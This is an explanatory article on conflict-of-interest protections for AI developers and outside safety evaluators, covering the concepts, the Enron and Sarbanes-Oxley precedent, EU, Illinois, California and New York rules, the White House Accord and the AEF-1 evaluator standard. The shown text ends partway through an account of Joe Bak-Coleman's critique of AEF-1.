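# Conflict-of-interest protections in AI companies and safety evaluators: the rules and their adoption

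## What a conflict of interest is in AI development and safety evaluation

Companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, assess how dangerous those models are before releasing them, and they sometimes ask outsiders to check. Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the result. Executives hold shares whose value may depend on the launch. Safety staff draw a salary from the company they are checking, and outsiders need the company's permission, and often its money, to test an unreleased model. Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep these stakes from influencing the assessment. Medicine and accounting have had such rules for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

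### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person or body with a duty to judge impartially also stands to gain or lose from the judgement. The standard account, the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), distinguishes a primary interest, which a professional has a duty to serve, from secondary interests such as money, promotion, recognition or favours to friends. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will have too much influence. For someone testing an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate account of what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Wanting the fee is a legitimate secondary interest.

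A conflict of interest is therefore a risk that exists before anyone makes a judgement. Bias occurs when the secondary interest actually distorts the judgement. Misconduct is a breach of a rule or law, such as falsifying a score or destroying test logs. An evaluator with a large stake may still report honestly. Bias can also arise without a stake, for example from attachment to a favourite theory. People who are told they have a conflict often take it as an attack on their ethics. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the chapter that sets out the definition, says that the finding is about a person's situation and does not judge their character.

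Someone in that position may still point to their record. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. A better defence is that people should judge the results and ignore the finances. The committee replied that most people who depend on a professional judgement cannot check it, that experts may be able to check it only after the harm, and that many decisions are close calls where several answers look defensible. How far this applies to AI depends on the test. If an evaluator publishes its tasks and the model is on sale, anyone competent can rerun the work, so the evaluator's finances matter less. If the model is unreleased and the test is a confidential set of questions about pathogens, outsiders cannot rerun it and have to trust the evaluator.

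Conflict-of-interest policies focus on money. The committee thought money was easier to count than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, but not more corrupting. It also noted research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions and that people may not notice the influence. This is a reason not to limit the rules to large sums.

A conflict of interest differs from a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties clash and neither involves private gain. An evaluator faces a conflict of obligation if she has promised a developer confidentiality and then finds a danger the public ought to know about. Conflict-of-interest rules will not resolve this kind of conflict.

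### The parties

A developer, the company that builds and releases an AI model, is the first to judge whether the model is safe. Its leaders decide whether to release it, and a delay can reduce the company's revenue, let rivals get ahead and shrink the leaders' own wealth. Its safety staff test the model with access that outsiders lack, but the leaders set their pay and can fire them. The NTIA, a US government agency, found in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluation was then more mature than external evaluation and a sensible starting point, but unlikely to be enough, since companies may be more forgiving of themselves. The engineers' association IEEE wrote in its comment to the agency, "Allowing developers to certify their own software is a clear conflict of interest."

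Outside evaluators test a model or investigate a developer's evidence about it. Outside auditors check a developer's practices or claims against stated criteria and give an opinion. Either kind of work is assurance work when outsiders rely on the result. Commercial work is the consulting, products and other services that the same body sells to a developer. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Some legislative proposals would add independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against set safety outcomes.

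Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models with public money. They don't depend on fees from developers, but their governments may want the developers' investment. Nonprofit evaluators depend on funders, who can have interests of their own.

People often call everyone outside the developer a "third party", which is looser than the technical usage. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines the terms by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

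- First-party assessment comes from whoever provides the product. The standard counts owners, investors and promoters here, and also an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.
- Second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. Regulators who protect consumers and the public can fall here too.
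- Third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

Under the standard's definitions, a contractor who tests an AI model under the developer's direction may be doing first-party work, even if the developer describes it differently. A government institute acting for the public may be a second party. The standard treats independence as freedom from another body's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A testing firm can therefore be free of a developer's control, and so count as a third party, while relying on that developer's fees for its income.

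Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, treats independence as a matter of degree. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) ranks assessments from low to high independence according to whether the developer controls which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and how much they disclose. In a later talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen placed some contracted outside teams in the middle of the scale because their contracts may limit what they can share and when. At the top she placed people with no contract, who can say what they like but may lack the technical access to verify much. This tension between independence and access makes independent assessment harder in AI than in fields where the law gives inspectors access.

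### How an interest reaches a judgement

Fees are the most obvious source of conflict. A contingent fee depends on what the assessment finds, so the evaluator has a direct financial interest in the result. A flat fee creates a subtler conflict, because the evaluator hopes to have its contract renewed. Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and discovers a serious flaw a week before launch. Even if the developer makes no threats, the firm knows that reporting the flaw could lose it the contract when it comes up for renewal in December.

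Owning shares in a developer ties a person's wealth to the company's. For example, a safety lead with a few million dollars in unvested stock might sign off on a release that will probably raise the stock's price. An outside expert who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive, because they gain from a damning report on the developer.

An evaluator's need for continued access to a developer's models can create a conflict of interest even if the developer pays it nothing. An evaluator that publishes a harsh assessment might not be invited to test the next model. Evaluators build their reputations on seeing models early, so this risk may matter even to a nonprofit that refuses every fee. The pressure is greater where the developer also has a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the evaluator's published report, because the evaluator then has to decide how hard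 to fight over each cut.

Both past and prospective jobs can create conflicts of interest. For example, a researcher might leave a developer and six months later assess safeguards she helped design, while a colleague on her new team is due to interview with that developer next month. Personal ties can create similar conflicts without any employment link, such as when the evaluator's project lead is married to the manager of the model being tested.

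A donor's stake in an AI developer is the easiest conflict of interest to miss, because the person doing the evaluation doesn't hold the stake. A nonprofit can truthfully state that it takes nothing from developers while its largest donor owns a block of shares in one of them.

### The protections

No protection closes every channel, and some close less than their names suggest.

| Protection | What it requires | What it can close | What it leaves open |
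|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Assessors hold no shares in developers they assess and accept no contingent fees | Shares, contingent fees, gifts | Access; the hope of renewal |
| Separating assurance from commercial work | A body that assesses a developer sells it nothing else | Consulting and product fees | The assessment fee itself |
| Recusal | A conflicted person steps out of a particular assessment or decision | Personal ties, one person's shares or past job | Interests of the whole organisation |
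| Cooling-off period | A minimum time passes between working for a developer and assessing it, or the reverse | Past and future jobs | Friendships, and stock kept from the old job |
| Limit on revenue from one client | No single developer supplies more than a set share of income | Dependence on one developer's fees | Access; smaller fees |
| Disclosure | The assessor publishes its interests | None by itself | Everything, though readers can discount for it |
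| Outside choice and payment | Someone other than the developer picks and pays the evaluator | Fees and the hope of renewal | Shares, jobs, ties, and the chooser's own interests |

Access hardly appears in the third column. Banning an interest in future access is not practical when the developer owns the model. A contract or law that guarantees the next round of access, whatever the last report found, would help. Having an outside party choose the evaluator provides this guarantee only if that party can also require the developer to grant access. Donors are also hard to place. A prohibition can reach them if the evaluator refuses money from anyone with a large holding in a developer, and disclosure can reveal them, but separation and revenue limits that count only developers as clients do not cover them.

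In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditors by who appoints them. An auditor selected by the company it audits has reason to be lenient so that the company selects it again. If a public body makes the selection, the auditor's wish to be selected again is a reason to do good work. They called these idealised types and added that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts anyway, for instance because they consult on the side. Changing who appoints auditors therefore does not by itself separate them from conflicting interests.

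Evaluators have begun to write conflict-of-interest protections into shared rules of their own, notably AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. American accounting law is the older model for separation.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the separation rule

Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest US accounting firms. It audited the energy company Enron and sold it consulting at the same time; the Los Angeles Times (2002) put the consulting at $27 million, on top of what Enron paid for the audit. Andersen also had future business in view. At a meeting in February 2001, according to documents that House investigators obtained and Fox News (2015) described, its accountants discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's own finance chief, who was earning money from a partnership that dealt with the company. They estimated that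 fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged the risks manageable and kept the client. (The business magazine CFO wrote of the $100 million as consulting fees Andersen was already getting. In the documents it was a forecast.)

Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, described the auditor's conflict to the Los Angeles Times: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." The conflict existed whether or not the fees had influenced Andersen's judgement, and Antle said there was not yet enough information to tell if they had. Andersen's chief executive dismissed the idea that money had made the firm less vigilant. Andersen (2002) admitted one error of judgement over an off-the-books entity but claimed that others had withheld critical information about the rest.

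The misconduct was separate from the conflict of interest. Andersen dismissed its lead Enron auditor over the destruction of documents. The firm gave up its US accounting licences after a guilty verdict in 2002, which the Supreme Court later overturned, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The trial was about the documents, so it could not establish whether consulting fees had made the audit less rigorous.

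Congress legislated without waiting for that answer, and the logic of conflict rules says it did not need to. Disclosure was already on the books. Under the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force from February 2001, most public companies had to tell shareholders about the non-audit services their auditor provided. Enron collapsed that December. The U.S. Congress, in its *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, went well past disclosure, and the main provisions now stand in section 78j-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*:

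- While a firm audits a public company, it may not sell that company bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations, actuarial services, outsourced internal audit, management or personnel functions, investment services, or legal and expert services unrelated to the audit. The audit oversight board can add to the list.
- Other services, including tax work, need advance approval from the company's audit committee, and the company must disclose the approval to investors. A narrow exception covers services worth no more than 5% of what the company pays its auditor that year, if the company did not recognise them as non-audit work at the outset and the committee approves them before the audit ends.
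- The lead partner and the reviewing partner must each step aside after five consecutive years on the same client.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on that company's audit, as the firm's employee, in the year before the audit begins.
- A committee of independent directors, who may take no consulting fee from the company, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The company supplies the money.

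An audit firm that breaks the rules on services, rotation or cooling-off for a company may not issue an audit report on that company. Congress also made it unlawful for a company's officers to coerce or mislead its auditor in order to distort the accounts.

The separation is only partial. The ban covers only the company under audit, so a firm can audit one company and consult for another. The firm can still do tax work for a company it audits if the audit committee approves, and the oversight board can grant exemptions case by case. Congress asked for a study of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but did not impose the requirement. The audited company still pays its auditor, although directors on its board now choose the firm instead of its executives.

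If the client-by-client ban were applied to AI, an evaluator could test one developer and sell consulting to another. Accounting firms have thousands of possible clients, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator's consulting customer this year is quite likely to be a developer it evaluates next year. A rule that covers only services sold during the assessment would not address this. Researchers have studied other audit markets to see whether such rules change what auditors report.

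### What different kinds of evidence can show

A statute or signed agreement establishes what someone must do and from what date, but not whether they comply. An evaluator's policy or a company's governance document shows that a protection exists on paper. A systematic count can show how common such documents are among the organisations sampled, but it misses any that are kept private, and an organisation without a document may still have the protection. Disclosures from an actual assessment are better evidence of practice because they can reveal who paid, who stepped aside and what the developer removed, but the parties usually write them and outsiders can seldom check them. Disputed cases can show that a route of influence exists and how people argued about it, but they come to light because somebody complained, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Experiments in other audit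 markets can isolate cause and effect in those markets, but applying the results to AI requires inference. Arguments about who should pay the evaluator offer reasons and designs that still need testing.

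## What laws and government agreements require

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois as the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models. The legislature did not define "independent." California has much more detailed independence rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Similarly, the European Union's strictest independence rules apply to audits of social media platforms and checks on certain high-risk products, while its provisions on outside testing of general-purpose AI models are loose and voluntary.

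The accounting rules that Congress passed after Enron combine a list of banned services, a cooling-off period, partner rotation and a board committee that picks the auditor. Legislators have borrowed some of these protections for AI, but none of the measures below has all four.

### Platforms, high-risk products and hiring tools

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closest to the accounting model. Its audit article, Article 37, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it concerns matters like content moderation and advertising rather than dangerous capabilities in AI models. Each platform chooses an auditor and pays for an audit at least once a year. The auditor must be independent of the platform and of any company connected to it, and three conditions spell out what that means:

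- The auditor has not sold them non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and promises not to for 12 months afterwards.
- It has not audited them under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- It does not take a contingent fee.

Without the promise about the following year, a platform could reward a lenient audit with a consulting contract. Consulting on unrelated matters is still allowed. A platform may cut confidential material from the public version of the audit report, but it must send regulators the full report and explain the cuts. Platforms that break the Act risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The duties have applied to the first designated platforms since August 2023.

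The EU AI Act uses notified bodies, organisations that national authorities approve to check whether high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Most conflict rules do not cover this last case, in which an assessor has a stake in a rival. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that could conflict with their independent judgement, especially consultancy. The Act does not specify a look-back period.

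The provider normally picks the notified body and pays its fees. Most providers of high-risk systems won't need one, because the Act lets them assess themselves in areas such as hiring, education and credit. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, like medical devices, that already need outside certification. A notified body that breaks Article 31 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the other laws covered here put the financial penalty on the company under assessment instead. The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

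New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's rules disqualify an auditor who

- is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool,
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit, or
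- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

The first bar has no time limit, so someone who worked on the tool ten years ago still can't audit it. The other two apply only during the audit, so an auditor could sell the vendor's shares the day before it starts or take a job with the vendor the day after it ends. The law does not specify who chooses or pays the auditor; in practice, employers and vendors commission the audits. Penalties range from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

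### The EU code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build, fall outside the notified-body system. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable ones to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but allows developers to do all of the evaluation in-house. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the EU recommends third-party evaluators but does not require them.

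The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the recommendation in concrete terms. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It doesn't need external evaluators if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to find one. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

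A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. None of these conditions is about money, shares or past jobs. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. If developers read "independent" strictly, fewer of those organisations qualify and it becomes easier to use the second exception and proceed without an evaluator, whereas a loose reading lets developers appoint an evaluator with a conflict.

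The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators suitable access, information and time, which could make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill. The Code's word for the required access is "appropriate", and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, pointed out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. It may mean best practice, the state of the art, or some more innovative process. They proposed matching these to three levels of access:

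- querying the model and seeing its outputs, with minimal information about it;
- limited access to the model's internals, with substantial information;
- full access to the internals, including the ability to fine-tune the model, with comprehensive information.

That is the researchers' interpretation, and it isn't binding. They noted that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard is so loose that it would be hard to say whether allowing so little time breaches it.

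The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The Code has no penalty of its own for using an evaluator with a conflict of interest.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

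The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the developer has to follow what it publishes. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls but does not have to test any models. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit even if its model is dangerous. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing or any independence rules for the testers.

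Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, subject to two strict rules. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results.

The Act also doesn't define "financial interest." Shares surely count, and the audit fee can't, because the Act expressly allows it. A court could plausibly rule either way on a consulting contract. The Act sets no look-back period, no cooling-off period, and no limit on how many years the same auditor can stay, and it doesn't ban auditors from reviewing controls they helped to design. A safety manager could leave a developer in March and sign its audit in April, as long as she has sold her stock.

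The law addresses some remaining conflicts through disclosure. The auditor's report must name the people involved, explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts those people have. The legislature evidently expected some people with conflicts to take part, since it required their conflicts to be listed. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

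The developer may redact the report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A developer would struggle to justify removing an auditor's shareholding on any of these grounds. But the state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if they request the report. Illinois is weaker here than the Digital Services Act, which gives regulators the full report. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so investigators might obtain it later.

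Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict. It does protect a developer's safety staff if they report a violation, and they may be the most likely to notice one.

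The Act's disclosure rule could help identify conflicts involving an evaluator's donors. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state agency, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, along with former holders from the previous five years. Anyone who can see the list of owners could compare it with an evaluator's funders. The agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act does not clearly require it to publish the owners' names.

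### California

California's two laws deal with the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. The first sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Registered auditors must follow these independence rules:

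- An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any tie, whether through money, business, a job or something else, that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
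- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
- A person working on the audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part.

The agency can add further standards. The rule against self-review improves on Illinois's requirements. So does the broad wording on business relationships, although someone will have to decide what "reasonably be expected" means in practice. The rule on future jobs is weaker. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version covers only the period of the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. The legislature also narrowed the look-back, which in an earlier draft covered any auditor the client had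 employed in the past 12 months.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms satisfy California's independence rules if they comply with their own profession's rules, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Accountants have long had detailed independence rules, so this isn't obviously a loophole, but two firms auditing the same developer could be working under different rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the investigation goes to the California Board of Accountancy.

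Other auditors that commit a violation can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general or another enforcement authority, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law sets no fines. It protects an auditor's employees if they report violations, which is useful because a junior auditor may know that a partner is negotiating for a job. But an auditor doesn't have to tell the registry about its funders, owners or clients, and its report goes to the client with no required section on conflicts, so outsiders will have less information about conflicts than in Illinois.

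The bigger limitation is scope. The rules cover only audits that assess internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, so they probably would not apply to an evaluator who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen. They also would not automatically cover an Illinois audit. A firm that checked a developer against both states' laws in one engagement would have to meet both sets of rules.

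The second law creates a state designation for independent verification organizations. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages its conflicts, does not depend on the party it assesses for operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of that party's control. The assessed party may pay reasonable market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The law sets no look-back period and leaves the detail to the agency. The agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies to be assessed will have a say in the criteria for their assessors.

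A designated organization must report every year on changes to its governance policies and funding that bear on its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts that impair independence. The law does not require anyone to engage such an organization, or to undergo a covered audit, as a condition of developing or operating an AI system in California (Section 8898.4).

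Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. In one version, certification was a defence against lawsuits over harm from a model; in a later one, it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law says only that an audit is relevant to such a case without settling it. This reduces the value of a certificate, and with it the temptation to shop for a lenient certifier, but it may also mean that few developers bother. (The essay AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reported that SB 813 had failed. The legislative record lists it as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026.)

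### New York and other proposals

New York State's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, applies from 1 January 2027 and requires no audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) described the Illinois audit as having no analogue in New York or California law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three states use the same core template and that Illinois adds the audit. Under that template, developers publish a safety framework and report on how they assess their models. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also distinguished disclosure from verification, noting that outsiders in New York and California mostly rely on documents that developers write about themselves. Neither state requires an auditor to whom an independence rule could apply.

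AI Frontiers described two other schemes that would rely on licensed private verifiers. Under a pilot in Connecticut, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain verifiers. Under both schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, which is the main objection to the model. If Congress passed an audit requirement, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, provided the federal rules included independent audits at least roughly as strict.

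### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* listed the six as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

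The Accord has four layers: controls on a company's models, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an external assessor, and a board committee that oversees all of this. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduced the main clauses. Under the third layer, companies must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. Under the fourth, each company designates an "independent committee of the board of directors", which receives reports from the internal teams and the external assessor and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

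Both clauses use the word "independent", but the clauses The Tribune reproduced don't define it or specify which board members qualify. They don't bar shareholdings, consulting work or contingent fees, and they have no look-back period. The Accord's clauses have no equivalent of the post-Enron ban on consulting fees for audit committee members, so a director with a consulting contract from the company could sit on the safety committee. The outside assessor checks whether the controls do what the company intended, not whether they are good enough.

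Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to define what counts as independence for their own assessors.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable and carries no penalty. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

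### The provisions side by side

| Instrument | Is an outside assessment required? | Barred ties | Look-back | Who chooses and pays | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, yearly, for very large platforms and search engines | Related non-audit services; contingent fees; over ten years as auditor | 12 months before, and 12 months after | Platform | Platform: up to 6% of turnover | August 2023 for the first platforms |
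| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Only for some high-risk systems | Economic ties to provider or its competitors; design work; conflicting consultancy | No fixed period | Provider, normally | Notified body: up to €15m or 3% of turnover | August 2025 for the bodies; December 2027 and August 2028 for high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | None in the qualifying conditions | None in the qualifying conditions | Developer chooses | None of its own; fines for breaching the AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
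| NYC Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly, for hiring tools | Work on the tool; employment; financial interests | Unlimited for work on the tool; none for other ties | Not specified; employers and vendors in practice | Employer: $500 to $1,500 per violation | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly | Undefined "financial interest"; contingent fees | None | Developer | Developer: up to $1m, then $3m | January 2028 |
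| California AB 1405 | No | Interests likely to impair independence; self-review; job talks during the audit | 12 months, for the client's former staff | Client may pay; choice not specified | Auditor: removal from registry, referral | January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | Operational dependence; control; contingent fees | None yet | Assessed party may pay; use is voluntary | Verifier: loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
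| New York RAISE Act | No | None | None | Not applicable | None for auditor conflicts | January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Promised, not legally required | None in the published clauses | None | Company chooses; payment not specified | None | Signed September 2026; no start date in the published clauses |

Suppose a consulting firm earned $20 million last year helping a developer sell its models to banks, and now wants to audit the same developer's safety controls. Under a rule like the one in the Digital Services Act, it could probably go ahead, because sales advice has little to do with safety controls. The notified-body rule would probably stop it if the consulting work is still going on, because of the rule's wording on marketing and consultancy. New York City's ban on auditors who have distributed the product might also stop it, even years later. In Illinois, the answer depends on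 whether a consulting contract is a "financial interest". In California, it depends on whether the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the firm's judgement or, if the firm is a licensed accountancy practice, on the accountants' code. The Accord would let its signatories hire the firm immediately.

### What the texts cannot show

As of October 2026, no one has yet had to comply with the state laws on AI developers and their auditors. No developer has had to commission an Illinois audit, no auditor has had to register in California, and California's agency still has more than a year to write its criteria for verification organizations. Illinois requires developers to retain an auditor each year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first published reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029. Until then, nobody can know whether auditors will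 list their conflicts candidly or how much developers will redact.

The current text of these laws shows the minimum that legislators agreed on, but enforcement could make it much stricter or leave it with almost no effect. The Illinois attorney general could treat consulting revenue as a financial interest or ignore it. California's agency has the power to add independence standards, so it could restore the cooling-off period that legislators dropped.

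Compliance with older laws is better documented. Platforms began publishing audit reports under the Digital Services Act in late 2024, and researchers have counted how many employers post the bias audits that New York City requires. These records concern platforms and hiring software, where the auditor doesn't need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Of the laws and agreements in this section, only the Code of Practice already commits developers of general-purpose models to outside testing. When a developer tests without outsiders, the public often can't tell whether it is breaking its commitment or using one of the two exceptions.

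## The rules evaluators have written for themselves

None of the laws described so far stops someone who owns shares in an AI developer from testing that developer's unreleased models. Evaluators have had to decide for themselves which ties to accept. Some refuse developers' money altogether, while others think developers should pay the market price for evaluations.

The main standard evaluators share is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, founded and chairs the Forum, according to the *Governance* page on its website. The main author of the rules is therefore also subject to them. Adoption is voluntary. Almost ten months after the standard was published, NPR reported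 that evaluators still had no uniform set of rules and that power was unequal between them and AI companies.

### What AEF-1 requires

The standard is about 19 pages long. Section 2 contains the independence rules, and a checklist near the end turns them into questions for the evaluator to answer about a particular evaluation.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the evaluator be able to state that the developer, which the standard calls the "system provider", "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the standard, quotes this and other clauses in a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The clause treats independence much as the international testing vocabulary does, as freedom from another body's control. An evaluator that belonged to the developer would fail, but one that earned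 80% of its income from the developer might pass, since it could truthfully say that it takes no orders and hires whom it likes. The clause doesn't settle whether that much dependence counts as "financial control".

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Each evaluator therefore decides much of the detail, and two evaluators' policies can differ on, for example, whether to accept donations from a developer's staff.

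Section 2.4 is about disclosure. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Numbered items then ask about particular ties:

- Item 3 covers shareholdings in the evaluator. If a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator has to disclose the stake.
- Item 5 asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.
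- For families, the standard looks at direct equity that a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" or a dependent holds.

Transluce's policy defines direct equity as a holding tied to the value of one company, as opposed to a diversified fund. An evaluator whose pension is invested in a diversified fund therefore has no direct equity to report.

Under the wording of section 2.4, an evaluator can meet the general condition by disclosing a tie without ending it. So AEF-1 forbids control by the developer but relies on disclosure for many of the other channels.

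### Bak-Coleman's objections

In November, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and through people who move between the two. People involved in the Forum's work then contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1. This is the nearest thing to a reply from the Forum's side, but it doesn't answer his detailed objections, which came later. He read the standard and published the second post in December.

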